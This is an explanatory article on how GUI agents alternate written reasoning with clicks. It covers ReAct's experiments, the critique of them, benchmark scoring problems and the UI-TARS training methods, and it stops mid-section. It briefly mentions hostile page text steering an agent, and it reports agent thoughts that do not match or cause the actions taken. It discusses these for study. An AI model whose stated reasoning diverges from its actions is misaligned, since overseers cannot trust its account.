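# Reasoning and acting in turn: chain-of-thought and ReAct loops in agents that operate graphical interfaces

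## How a GUI agent reasons, acts and reads the screen

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the visible part of a program, including its windows, buttons, menus and text fields. A GUI agent is an AI model that operates software through that interface. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as moving a meeting from Friday to Monday, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. A GUI agent for desktop and web software is also called a computer-use agent. Much software can be operated only through its GUI. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of old business systems in finance and healthcare, and closed-source applications that outside code cannot call directly.

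Most of these agents run on a vision-language model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model writes a short passage of reasoning and then an action. A surrounding program executes the action and returns the new screen, and the model writes again. This pattern is called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", after the paper *ReAct* by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). Language models could already reason step by step before answering a question, a technique called chain-of-thought, but without looking anything up. Other systems chose actions with little or no written reasoning. Yao and colleagues interleaved the two and reported gains in a text game and on a simulated shopping site.

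### Observations and actions

After each action, the agent receives an observation. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used desktop test built on real operating systems, the observation can be a screenshot of the whole desktop, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured text list of the elements on the screen, designed to let screen readers and similar software describe a page to people who cannot see it. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test on professional software, adds a third form called Set-of-Marks, a screenshot with a number drawn on each usable element, so that the agent can answer "click 9" instead of working out the element's position. Web agents often get a matching text list of the numbered elements. In an example from *SCUBA* (2025), which tests agents on Salesforce business software, item 2 is a search box and item 9 is a button showing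 three notifications.

None of these forms is reliable everywhere. Accessibility trees in real applications are often incomplete, out of date or misleading, as *Tactile* (2026) notes. The code behind a web page can also be very long. In *Efficient GUI Agents*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) cite raw inputs of up to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. A screenshot is smaller and matches what a person would see, but it doesn't mark which shapes respond to a click.

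The form in which an agent receives the screen can greatly affect how many tasks it completes. In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) varied only this form, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 throughout. The model completed 4.72% of their phone tasks from plain screenshots, 28.15% from a text list of elements, and 32.68% from a numbered screenshot plus the tree. That gap is due as much to GPT-4.1 as to screenshots. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a phone agent that looks only at the current screenshot and completes 82.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on live Android apps.

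Most of a GUI agent's actions are mouse and keyboard operations. OSWorld's list includes clicking at a pair of coordinates, typing text, pressing key combinations, dragging and scrolling. Xie and colleagues added WAIT, DONE and FAIL, which have no physical counterpart. The agent uses FAIL when it judges a task impossible.

After an agent decides to press Save, it must turn that description into the right element or point on the screen, a step called grounding. An agent can reason correctly and still fail at this step, for example by missing a small checkbox. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test on healthcare paperwork, agents with the accessibility tree have little grounding to do because they pick an element by its identifier, while agents with only a screenshot must infer its location. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) uses only screenshots. It gives positions on a 1000 × 1000 grid, which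 the test software rescales to a screen of 1280 × 800 pixels, so the point (500, 250) becomes pixel (640, 200).

### The loop

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, write the loop compactly. Let $q$ be the task, $r_t$ the thought at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $o_t$ the observation that follows it. A GUI agent starts with a screen already in view, so add $o_0$ for the opening screen. The context before step $t$ is then

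$$x_t = (q,\, o_0,\, r_1, a_1, o_1,\, \ldots,\, r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The model, written $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of that context. In a ReAct loop the agent first samples a thought, given the context:

$$r_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t).$$

It then samples an action, given both the context and the new thought:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, r_t).$$

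An agent acting directly skips the thought:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t).$$

The software returns $o_t$, the new items are added to the context, and the cycle repeats until the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps.

A thought does not change the software. Yao and colleagues treat it as an action that returns no observation and changes only the agent's context. It can therefore help only by making some later action more or less likely, and mistaken thoughts stay in the context along with good ones.

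A thought can guide actions beyond the next one. Cheng and colleagues took successful runs on science and shopping tasks, kept the thoughts up to a certain turn, deleted all later ones, and had the model propose each subsequent action four times. Some thoughts supported only the action right after them, while others were enough for the model to recover the original actions several turns later. An agent that acts without first writing a thought at step five may therefore still be following a plan it wrote at step one, unlike an agent that has never written anything.

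The formula for $x_t$ keeps every observation, which is useful because the screen shows only part of the software's state. Hu and colleagues list application memory, files, databases, network conditions and the operating system's state as things that can be hidden. A settings page may look the same whether or not the server has stored the last change, and the agent can tell the difference only from the record of earlier steps. Researchers call such a problem partially observable.

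Old screenshots, however, take up many tokens and a lot of memory. *Less is More* (2025) tested a small model on recorded phone tasks. Given only the current screenshot, an input of 327 tokens, the model got 62.5% of steps right. Adding the four previous actions as text used 81 more tokens and raised accuracy to 66.0%. Adding the four previous screenshots as well raised it to 69.0%, but the input grew to 1,551 tokens. The text therefore provided about half of the improvement with a small fraction of the added tokens. Bai and colleagues report that five screenshots can take more than 80 GB of memory on a graphics processor.

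Developers therefore trim the history. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) uses a common scheme that keeps only the most recent few steps. *HyMobileAgent* drops every past screenshot and keeps a written history, while *SecAgent* (2026) keeps a running summary with a single earlier screenshot and action. Trimming does not always hurt performance. *HiconAgent* (2025) found that the most useful length of history varied from step to step, and that a longer history did not necessarily give the best action. In the GPT-4.1 experiments, Im and colleagues replaced the raw log of past outputs with a summary written after each new screen, and completion rose from 32.68% to 42.72%. The drawback of trimming is that a detail visible only on a discarded screen, such as an order number, is lost unless a thought or summary recorded it.

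### A worked task

In this invented example, the task is to stop a document-sharing app from sending emails about new comments but keep its phone alerts. The opening screen shows a list of documents, with a gear icon in the top right corner.

| Step | Thought | Action | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings are probably behind the gear. Open it, find the option for comment emails, turn it off. | click (1210, 36) | A settings page with a side menu: Account, Email, Notifications, Privacy. |
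| 2 | The task is about emails, so the option should be under Email. | click (140, 210) | A page headed "Email" with two addresses, each beside a Remove button. Nothing about comments. |
| 3 | This page manages addresses, not which messages go out. Nothing has changed yet. Try Notifications. | click (140, 260) | A grid. The row "Comments" has ticks under both "Email" and "Phone". |
| 4 | Two ticks in the Comments row. Clear the one under Email and leave the one under Phone. | click (620, 300) | The Email box is empty, the Phone box still has its tick, and a message reads "Saved". |
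| 5 | Comment emails are off, phone alerts are on, and the app has saved the change. | DONE | The run ends. |

The agent made its mistake at step 2. The thought behind that step was sensible, and nothing on the screen at that moment contradicted it. The evidence against it appeared only in the next observation, and the agent used that evidence in its thought at step 3.

Suppose the agent had written its whole plan at the start: open settings, choose Email, switch off Comments, finish. The third step would fail because the page of addresses has no Comments switch. If the plan names the control, the program looks for it, finds nothing and stops. If the plan uses coordinates from an older version of the app, the outcome may be worse, because the click at (620, 300) might now hit a Remove button. The agent would then complete the plan with an address missing and the comment emails still on.

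Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a fixed list of clicks is fragile because the meaning of a click depends on the current page, and later options often appear only after the agent has acted. But a loop that rereads every page also lets hostile text on a page steer the next action, so they want websites to offer named functions that an agent can assemble into a fixed program beforehand. With a single function for switching off comment emails, the agent would have had no menu to misjudge.

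In the table, the agent uses its thoughts to plan, track progress and interpret the screen. It plans a route at step 1. It tracks progress when it notes that "nothing has changed yet" at step 3 and makes the final check at step 5. Interpreting the screen means working out what the page is for and which parts matter, as when the agent recognises a page of addresses or sees that one row holds two separate ticks. This is a different skill from grounding, so an agent can know that the left-hand tick controls email and still fail to hit it.

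Some developers now build this division into the format. *GUI-Rise* (2025) separates an estimate of progress from the reasoning about the next action. The training data in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) sort each thought into observation, reflection, planning, decision and memory. *HyMobileAgent* also uses five fields, one of which states the result the agent expects from its action. If step 2 had included "expect a list of email types with switches", the mismatch on the next screen would have been hard to miss.

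Much of the difficulty seems to lie in these jobs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced each of 122 genuine failures to its earliest decisive mistake. Errors in planning and in checking and responding to results outnumbered errors in execution and grounding.

### Static and interactive tests

A static benchmark tests a model against a recording. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes how, at each step, the model sees the recorded screenshot and a history rebuilt from the recording, proposes an action, and gets credit if it matches the recorded one. Because the test runs no live software, it takes few resources and is easy to repeat.

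If the worked task were scored this way, against a recording that goes straight from the gear to Notifications, the click on Email would count as an error, and the test would then show the Notifications page anyway. The agent would never see the page of addresses, so the test would not check its recovery. An agent that typed "comments" into a settings search box would also lose the point, even though that is a good route.

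Im and colleagues counted an average of 2.95 valid actions per step across 508 phone tasks. They also tested one agent on 105 AndroidWorld tasks. It completed 30.63% in the live apps but only 16.18% in a static test against a single recorded path. Human judges who reviewed the live runs put the completion rate at 32.27%. Giving credit for every valid action raised the static score to 33.97%, close to the judges' figure, but such a test still cannot let an agent go off course and recover.

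Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, put the relation between the two kinds of score into a formula. If every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and the agent never reaches a screen that the recordings lack, then its chance of completing a live task satisfies

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta).$$

Here $H$ is the maximum number of steps, $M$ is the average probability of choosing the recorded action, and $\eta$ is the average probability of choosing a different action that is also valid. $C$ measures how far the screens the agent visits depart from the recorded ones, and its best value is 1. If $M = 0.90$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, the formula guarantees at least 75% success over five steps but gives no guarantee over twenty. A good static score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed at long tasks, and the guarantee no longer holds once a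 mistake leads to an unrecorded screen.

An interactive benchmark lets the agent operate live software and judges the result, typically with a script that inspects files, settings or the final page. The agent can take any route and has a chance to recover from mistakes, but the script can misjudge the result. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five such benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of those cases, the script had rejected a valid solution. In the others, the task itself was broken. One, for example, required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from none of 24 runs in WorkArena, a test on business software, to 21.7% in two of the web benchmarks. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't estimate how many runs were wrongly marked as passes.

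A check on the final state also doesn't cover the steps the agent took to reach it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, tracked eleven models step by step through 169 tasks on physical Android phones and found that 51.24% of the successful runs included a deviation or a loop. Many of these detours may be as harmless as step 2 in the table, but a script that reads only the Comments row would also pass an agent that had deleted an address on the way. *LegacyWorld* (2026) reports that failed runs, too, can leave lasting changes in files and records, which a failure mark alone does not show.

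Live software in a laboratory also presents fewer complications than a phone in everyday use. Many commercial apps won't run on an emulator, the simulated phone that researchers often use for testing. According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, this makes expired logins, payment checks and permission dialogs hard to include in a test, so the agent's developers ran it mainly on several hundred physical phones.

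## ReAct in a text game and on a shopping site

ReAct began as a way of prompting a language model, and its first tests used no screenshots. Yao and colleagues tried it on question answering, fact checking, a text game about household chores and a simulated online shop. The game and the shop are closest to GUI work because the agent must take many actions in a row and the result depends on all of them.

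### Adding language to the action space

An agent normally chooses from a fixed set of actions $A$ that its surroundings accept. Yao and colleagues added $L$, the set of everything that can be written in language:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L.$$

A thought is an action from $L$, which changes only the agent's context. In the text game, the agent types "think" followed by the thought, and the reply is always "OK."

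Because $L$ is unlimited, an agent trained from scratch could hardly learn which sentences are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, a large Google model already trained on language, without changing its weights. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each a person's record of thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern on a new task.

How often the agent thinks depends on the examples in its prompt. For question answering, the examples had a thought before almost every action. For the game and the shop, they had thoughts only at a few useful points, and the model decided when to write one. In an example about washing a lettuce, the person writes a plan and a list of likely places, then searches without writing another thought until they find the lettuce. GUI agents that write a thought before every click follow the question-answering pattern,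 though their tasks look more like the game.

### ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a household simulation played in text. The agent reads a list of the furniture in a room, receives a task such as putting a clean knife on a countertop, and types commands like "go to fridge 1". The six types of task are moving one object, moving two, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert program more than 50 steps to finish.

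For each task type, Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games with thoughts. Each prompt contained two of these games, and using every ordered pair gave six prompts. They made an action-only version, called Act, by deleting the thoughts, and ran both versions on 134 unseen games.

The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games and the best Act prompt 45%. The average ReAct prompt solved 57%, which is a better guide to what a new prompt would achieve. Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best Act prompt. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert games per task type, reached 37% in the best of its eight runs. ReAct also worked with GPT-3, which solved 78.4% using the examples that had worked best for PaLM.

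The benefit of thoughts varied with the task. Going by the best result for each type separately, thoughts raised success from 74% to 96% at heating and from 67% to 86% at cooling, but only from 88% to 92% at moving one object. Success at moving two objects was 41% with or without thoughts. Thoughts may help most when the agent has to do something to an object between finding it and putting it down.

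The clean-knife task shows how this can happen. The Act agent picked up a knife, went to a countertop and tried to clean the knife in the sink from there. The game returned "Nothing happens." The agent then went round the same countertops, repeating the same failed commands until the run ended. The ReAct agent, after picking up the knife, wrote that it needed to go to the sink next, and went there.

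### WebShop

WebShop is a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets an instruction, such as to find a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and must search, open products, choose options and press Buy Now. A web agent does similar work, but in WebShop the pages arrive as text and the agent clicks a button by naming it, so it has almost no grounding to do.

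Yao and colleagues used 500 test instructions and one example in the prompt. The score was the average share of the requested attributes that the purchased product had, and a purchase counted as a success only if the product met every requirement.

| Agent | Score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Trained by imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Trained by imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
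| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

The imitation agent learned from 1,012 human shopping records, and the reinforcement-learning agent from a further 10,587 instructions. Adding thoughts raised the success rate by about ten points but the score by only about four, which suggests that thoughts often turned near misses into exact matches. The human experts looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often.

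One instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The Act agent opened the first search result, a strawberry banana pack of 100 for $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent compared three results in a thought, opened the most promising one, chose apple cinnamon and the pack of 16, and got full marks. Yet in its last thought before choosing the options, it had named the pack of 6, an early example of an agent's actions not matching its written reasoning.

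### Planning or feedback

The thoughts might have helped the agent plan ahead, or only helped it keep track of the goal and the latest feedback. Yao and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld by rewriting the examples in the style of Inner Monologue, an earlier robot-control system whose "thoughts" covered only the state of the surroundings and what the robot still had to achieve. In the rewritten examples, a thought could restate the goal and name the current subgoal, but it couldn't note that a subgoal was complete, work out the next one, or suggest where an object was likely to be.

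The best of these restricted prompts solved 53% of the games, compared with 71% for the best full ReAct prompt. The averages were 48% and 57%. On the knife task, the restricted agent wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up a dirty one and put it on the counter. It then kept trying to put the same knife there again. Its plan had left out washing the knife, and it never revisited the plan in a later thought.

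The difference appears to come from planning, that is, writing down what is finished, what comes next and where to look. Access to feedback does not explain it, because both kinds of agent received the game's replies after every action. The experiment does not isolate the effect of planning, however, because the restricted agent also wrote thoughts much more often, repeating the same line before nearly every action. The restricted agent also did better at one task type, cleaning, where its best result was 68% against 58% for the other agent.

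### Where ReAct did worse

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. The ReAct agent could search Wikipedia and look up words within an article. It answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than chain-of-thought, which relied on the model's memory and got 29.4%. Act got 25.7%. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%.

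To explain the HotpotQA result, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. In some of these, the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The researchers suspected this happened because they always took the model's most probable next word. A further 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to find a new approach.

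The two methods thus had different weaknesses, and combining them worked better than using either alone. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the combined system sampled 21 chain-of-thought answers and took the most common one. This raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%.

### The "brittle foundations" critique

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) challenged the explanation for ReAct's success. They pointed out that in ALFWorld the prompt's examples always came from the same task type as the test, so an agent asked to heat something had just read two solved heating games. They argued that the agent succeeds mainly by imitating those games with the names changed, and that alternating thoughts with actions adds little.

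Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, which added action-only runs and WebShop. PaLM was no longer available, so they used newer models. They ran the GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 to limit the cost. They kept the test games the same and changed only the examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

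| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Act (no thoughts) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts merged into one at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| No thoughts, two failed commands added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| One example from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
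| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The bottom row is the critics' main evidence. With no matching example, every model failed at almost everything. This may be partly because the prompt didn't list the available commands. An agent that had to heat something was given only examples of moving an object, which didn't include the command for heating. But the researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Instruct to move two objects after giving it examples of moving one. Those examples contain every command the agent needs, yet its success rate still fell from 52% to 9%. This is strong evidence that the model relied heavily on its examples.

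A test with synonyms is less convincing. When the researchers replaced names in the examples, such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate dropped to 1.6%. But the replacement also changed letters inside other words, turning "potato" into "saucepanato" and the command "open" into "oballpointpen". An agent that copied the garbled command would fail even if it understood every synonym.

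The evidence against alternating thoughts and actions is mixed. All the GPT models did better with the thoughts merged at the start, while Claude did slightly worse, by four games out of 60. The agent in the merged version still writes a plan before it acts, so the result doesn't show that written reasoning is useless. The result also depends on the setting. Bhambri and colleagues note that merging is possible because ALFWorld does not change on its own. "Once I find the object, take it" is good advice in any of these games, but a plan like that would help less on a website whose options appear only after a click.

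The content of the thoughts sometimes mattered too. The placebo was a sentence about taking a deep breath and working step by step. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no worse with it than with real thoughts, but Claude solved 18 games instead of 34. In the original paper, Yao and colleagues took a failing ALFWorld run, deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another. The agent then solved the task. This is a single case, and the edits added information as well as correcting an error, but it shows that changing a thought's content can change what an agent does.

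The advantage of ReAct over Act measured on PaLM doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4 solved 42 of 60 games with Act, which omits the thoughts, and 16 with ReAct, a gap too large to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude did better with them.

Similarity between examples and test tasks cannot explain ReAct's original 26-point advantage over Act, though, because the PaLM prompts for both methods contained the same solved games and differed only in the thoughts. Similarity can still explain why both methods worked as well as they did.

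Some of the newer models' failures came from badly formatted commands. GPT-4o solved no ALFWorld games under any prompt because it added explanations to its commands, and the game accepts only exact commands. The Claude models also scored zero until the researchers told them to give only the action. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's success to 1%. After a thought, 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's commands were invalid. Low scores in these experiments can reflect trouble with the game's syntax as well as poor planning.

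The WebShop results have a similar problem, because the success rates are too low to show much about the effect of thoughts. No model succeeded on more than 8% of instructions under the main set of prompts, compared with 40.0% in the original ReAct test. GPT-4 succeeded on four of 50 instructions with Act (8%) and two with ReAct (4%). Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the rates were lower because their randomly chosen instructions were less similar to the example. But Yao and colleagues had also used one example for 500 varied instructions, so a difference in set-up seems at least as likely.

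### Agents that need no examples

The critique is about agents that learn a task from examples in a prompt. Yao and colleagues had already found that training worked better than prompting for teaching a small model to reason and act. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA for PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. After training on 3,000 records of successful attempts, it became the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

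Researchers now often train agents on ALFWorld and WebShop by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward as the agent attempts tasks. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), the agents trained this way write a thought before every action. CRPS, one of the methods the paper compares, solves 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks and succeeds on 74.0% of WebShop instructions. The WebShop figure is higher than the human experts' 59.6%, though the two tests may not have used the same instructions. An agent that has learned from its own attempts does not need a solved game of the same type in its prompt, so the critics' explanation does not directly apply to it.

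But high scores alone don't show that the thoughts are responsible. The agents in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) train and run on the same two environments without written thoughts. Their prompt gives the task, the recent history, the current observation and a list of permitted actions, but no solved examples. The researchers argue that a false statement in a thought can lead to a bad decision, and that going to a place or picking up an object often needs little deliberation. Leaving out the thoughts also cut training from about seven days to two.

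In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one environment at a time and tested it on others, using ALFWorld, WebShop, a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated science laboratory. Writing thoughts did not improve results in the training environment, but it helped preserve performance in the other environments, which otherwise tended to fall as training went on. Agents trained on ALFWorld generalized worst to the other environments.

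A broader form of the critique therefore still applies to trained agents. Much as the prompted agents depended on matching examples, trained agents can do well on tasks like the ones they practised and get worse at others. But the benefit of thoughts appears on unfamiliar tasks, so an experiment that tests only familiar ones can miss it.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a possible reason. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to respond to many different contexts. Writing a thought changes the model's context and may bring out an ability it already has. If that leads to a reward, training makes such thoughts more common. The researchers explored this idea with a small model in a grid world. To their surprise, the earlier learning helped even when the model could not "think", so it is hard to separate the benefit of thoughts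 from the benefit of what the model already knows.

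## Agents trained to reason before each click

A recording of someone using a computer contains screens, clicks and keystrokes, but not the person's reasons for acting. An agent trained on such recordings can learn to act without writing a thought first. To teach it to write one, developers must add thoughts to the recordings, and they have mostly had another AI model write them. What the agent can learn from these thoughts depends on how that model writes them and what information it is given about the recorded action.

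### Four texts for every step

In an early attempt, *Android in the Zoo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed chain-of-action-thought, a format that divides the reasoning at each step of a phone task into four short texts. The step below is invented but follows their templates. The task is to check the Spotify app's settings, and the phone is showing its home screen.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
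|---|---|---|
| Screen description | Name the type of screen and its main contents | An Android home screen with a search bar and icons for Phone, Messages, Chrome and Camera. |
| Action think | Estimate progress, pick out relevant details and list possible actions | Reflection: The task has not started. Think: There is no Spotify icon here. Possible actions are opening the app drawer or searching for Spotify. |
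| Next action description | State the chosen action in words | Scroll up to open the app drawer. |
| Action result | Explain what the action changed and why that helps | By doing so, the full list of apps appears, and Spotify should be in it. |

The first three texts come before the action, and the fourth comes after it, based on a comparison of the old and new screens. The fourth is then added to the history that the agent reads at the next step.

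The recordings came from Android in the Wild, an older collection of 715,000 attempts at phone tasks. Many recordings did not match their instructions. Of 15 labelled as checking Spotify's settings, 13 never opened Spotify. Ten annotators checked a sample, and the final dataset has 2,504 tasks and 18,643 screens. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, drafted the four texts, and three people checked them against the recorded actions.

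The prompt for describing each action showed GPT-4V the correct click, marked with a blue cross. The template for the thought did not include the correct action. But when an annotator found that the thought and the action description conflicted, GPT-4V rewrote the thought with the corrected description in its prompt, so some of the thoughts explain an answer it had already been given.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the format on 50 recordings by prompting models without training them. GPT-4V chose the recorded action on 62.8% of steps when its prompt listed past actions, 64.1% with ordinary chain-of-thought, and 73.5% with the new format. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max gained less. In the paper's detailed results, Gemini did slightly worse with the new format (53.3%) than with a plain list of past actions (54.5%), so only GPT-4V's gain looks substantial.

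When the new format replaced chain-of-thought, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 21% to 57% at typing and from 10% to 35% at stopping, while its accuracy on clicks stayed at about 86%. To type or stop at the right moment, an agent has to know what has already happened, for example whether the search box is active. The chain-of-thought prompt contained no history, while the new format supplied past actions and their results. The comparison is therefore partly a test of giving the agent this history.

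The training experiment supports that interpretation. Zhang and colleagues trained AUTO-UI, a small model with about one billion parameters, on different combinations of the texts. The model received the screen description and the previous action's result as input, and learned to write the thought and the action description.

| Text added to the recordings | Steps correct |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
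| Result of the previous action | 48.4% |
| Thought and action description | 36.9% |
| Previous result, thought and action description | 47.7% |
| All four texts | 37.4% |

The full method's advantage over no added text, about 13 points, comes almost entirely from the previous action's result. AUTO-UI's usual history listed action types and coordinates, which made it hard to tell how far a task had progressed. With the result described in words, AUTO-UI stopped correctly 79% of the time instead of 60%. Adding thoughts to the result raised click accuracy from 29.4% to 32.2% but lowered scrolling accuracy from 78.5% to 61.4%. The model shrinks every screenshot to 224 × 224 pixels and can't match a detailed description to the image, which may explain the drop with all four texts.

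CogAgent, a larger model with 18 billion parameters, was not trained on the dataset, but it improved from 44.5% to 53.3% when the researchers put the dataset's thoughts into its prompt. Annotators had already checked these thoughts against the correct actions. The result shows that a model can use good thoughts it is given, but not whether it can produce them.

### Thoughts for actions that had none

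In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University made thoughts part of a much larger training programme. They trained the open model Qwen2-VL on about 50 billion tokens, including labelled screenshots, recorded tasks and some six million illustrated software tutorials. The agent views the interface only through screenshots. At each step it receives the current screenshot, up to five earlier ones, and the text of all its previous thoughts and actions.

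Qin and colleagues call the agent's written deliberation "System 2" reasoning, after the psychologists' term for slow, effortful thinking, and call acting directly "System 1". They wanted the agent's thoughts to show five habits: breaking a task into parts, keeping the overall goal in view, noticing when a part is finished, trying things out, and correcting mistakes.

Their recorded tasks had no thoughts, so they added them in two ways. The first, called ActRe, gives a vision-language model (VLM) the task $q$, the earlier steps, the current screen $o_n$ and the action $a_n$ that the person took there. The model writes a thought to go before that action:

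$$t_n = \mathrm{VLM}\big(q,\,(o_1,t_1,a_1),\ldots,(o_{n-1},t_{n-1},a_{n-1}),\,o_n,\,a_n\big).$$

A model that receives $a_n$ as an input can easily write a thought that agrees with the action, but it never has to work out what to do. In the earlier task of turning off emails about comments, suppose the recording shows a click on Notifications. A model given this click can write, "Comment emails are a kind of notification, so I should open Notifications." But "The task is about emails, so I should open Email" sounds just as reasonable. The person may have chosen correctly because they had used the app before. An agent trained on the first thought learns to give a confident reason for the choice without learning how to make that choice on an unfamiliar screen.

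Qin and colleagues recognised this problem. They warned that a thought written this way may match the action only superficially, with no causal connection between the two. Their second method, thought bootstrapping, hides the answer. An early version of UI-TARS reads the task, the history and the current screen, and proposes several pairs of a thought and an action:

$$(\hat t_i,\hat a_i) \sim \text{early UI-TARS}\big(q,\,(o_1,t_1,a_1),\ldots,(o_{n-1},t_{n-1},a_{n-1}),\,o_n\big).$$

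The researchers keep a thought only if the action generated with it matches the recorded one, $\hat a_i = a_n$. Each kept thought has therefore at least preceded a correct choice by a model that had not been shown the answer.

This is an improvement, but the filter is imperfect. On a screen with only two or three plausible buttons, a model can often reach the recorded action after a poor thought, or without using the thought. The filter also rejects good reasoning that leads to a different valid action. Im and colleagues counted nearly three valid actions per step in their phone tasks. If the early model never finds the recorded action, there is no thought to keep, so the hardest steps probably rely most on explanations written with that action already known. Qin and colleagues did not compare agents trained on each kind of thought, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

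### Learning from errors and corrections

Careful demonstrators make few mistakes, so their recordings give an agent little practice at recovering from them. An agent trained only on such recordings may keep clicking a button that does not respond. Qin and colleagues therefore had UI-TARS attempt tasks on hundreds of virtual machines. Simple rules removed runs with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that changed nothing. A vision-language model scored the rest, and annotators reviewed some of them and kept only the steps before the first error. The team trained the next version on these runs and repeated the process with new tasks.

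Annotators also turned the agent's errors into training data in two ways. In the first, they returned to the faulty step and wrote the correct thought and action. In the second, they left the error in place and wrote the step after it. For example, if the agent had accidentally closed a page it meant to bookmark, they wrote a thought acknowledging the mistake and an action reopening the page. During this training, the agent read its error as part of the history but learned to produce only the corrected steps, so that it would not learn to repeat the error.

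A final stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), also makes use of the wrong actions. Let $s$ be the task and history at the point of the error, $a$ the wrong action and $a'$ the correction. The model before this stage is $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of correct output. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$. Training reduces the quantity

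$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a'\mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)}\right)\right].$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely an action has become since the stage began. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the correction gains probability relative to the error.

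On OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps, DPO raised the 72-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 18.8% to 22.7%, but the 7-billion-parameter agent's only from 17.7% to 18.7%. Both agents had already trained on the corrections before DPO, so these gains measure only the effect of a further round of training that also pushed them away from the wrong actions, not the full value of learning from mistakes.

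### UI-TARS with and without thoughts

Qin and colleagues kept some recordings without thoughts in the training data, so UI-TARS could act with or without writing thoughts first. They compared the two modes by changing only the prompt. They used three static benchmarks whose training data the agent was trained on, one for websites and two for phones, and AndroidWorld, for which it had no matching training data.

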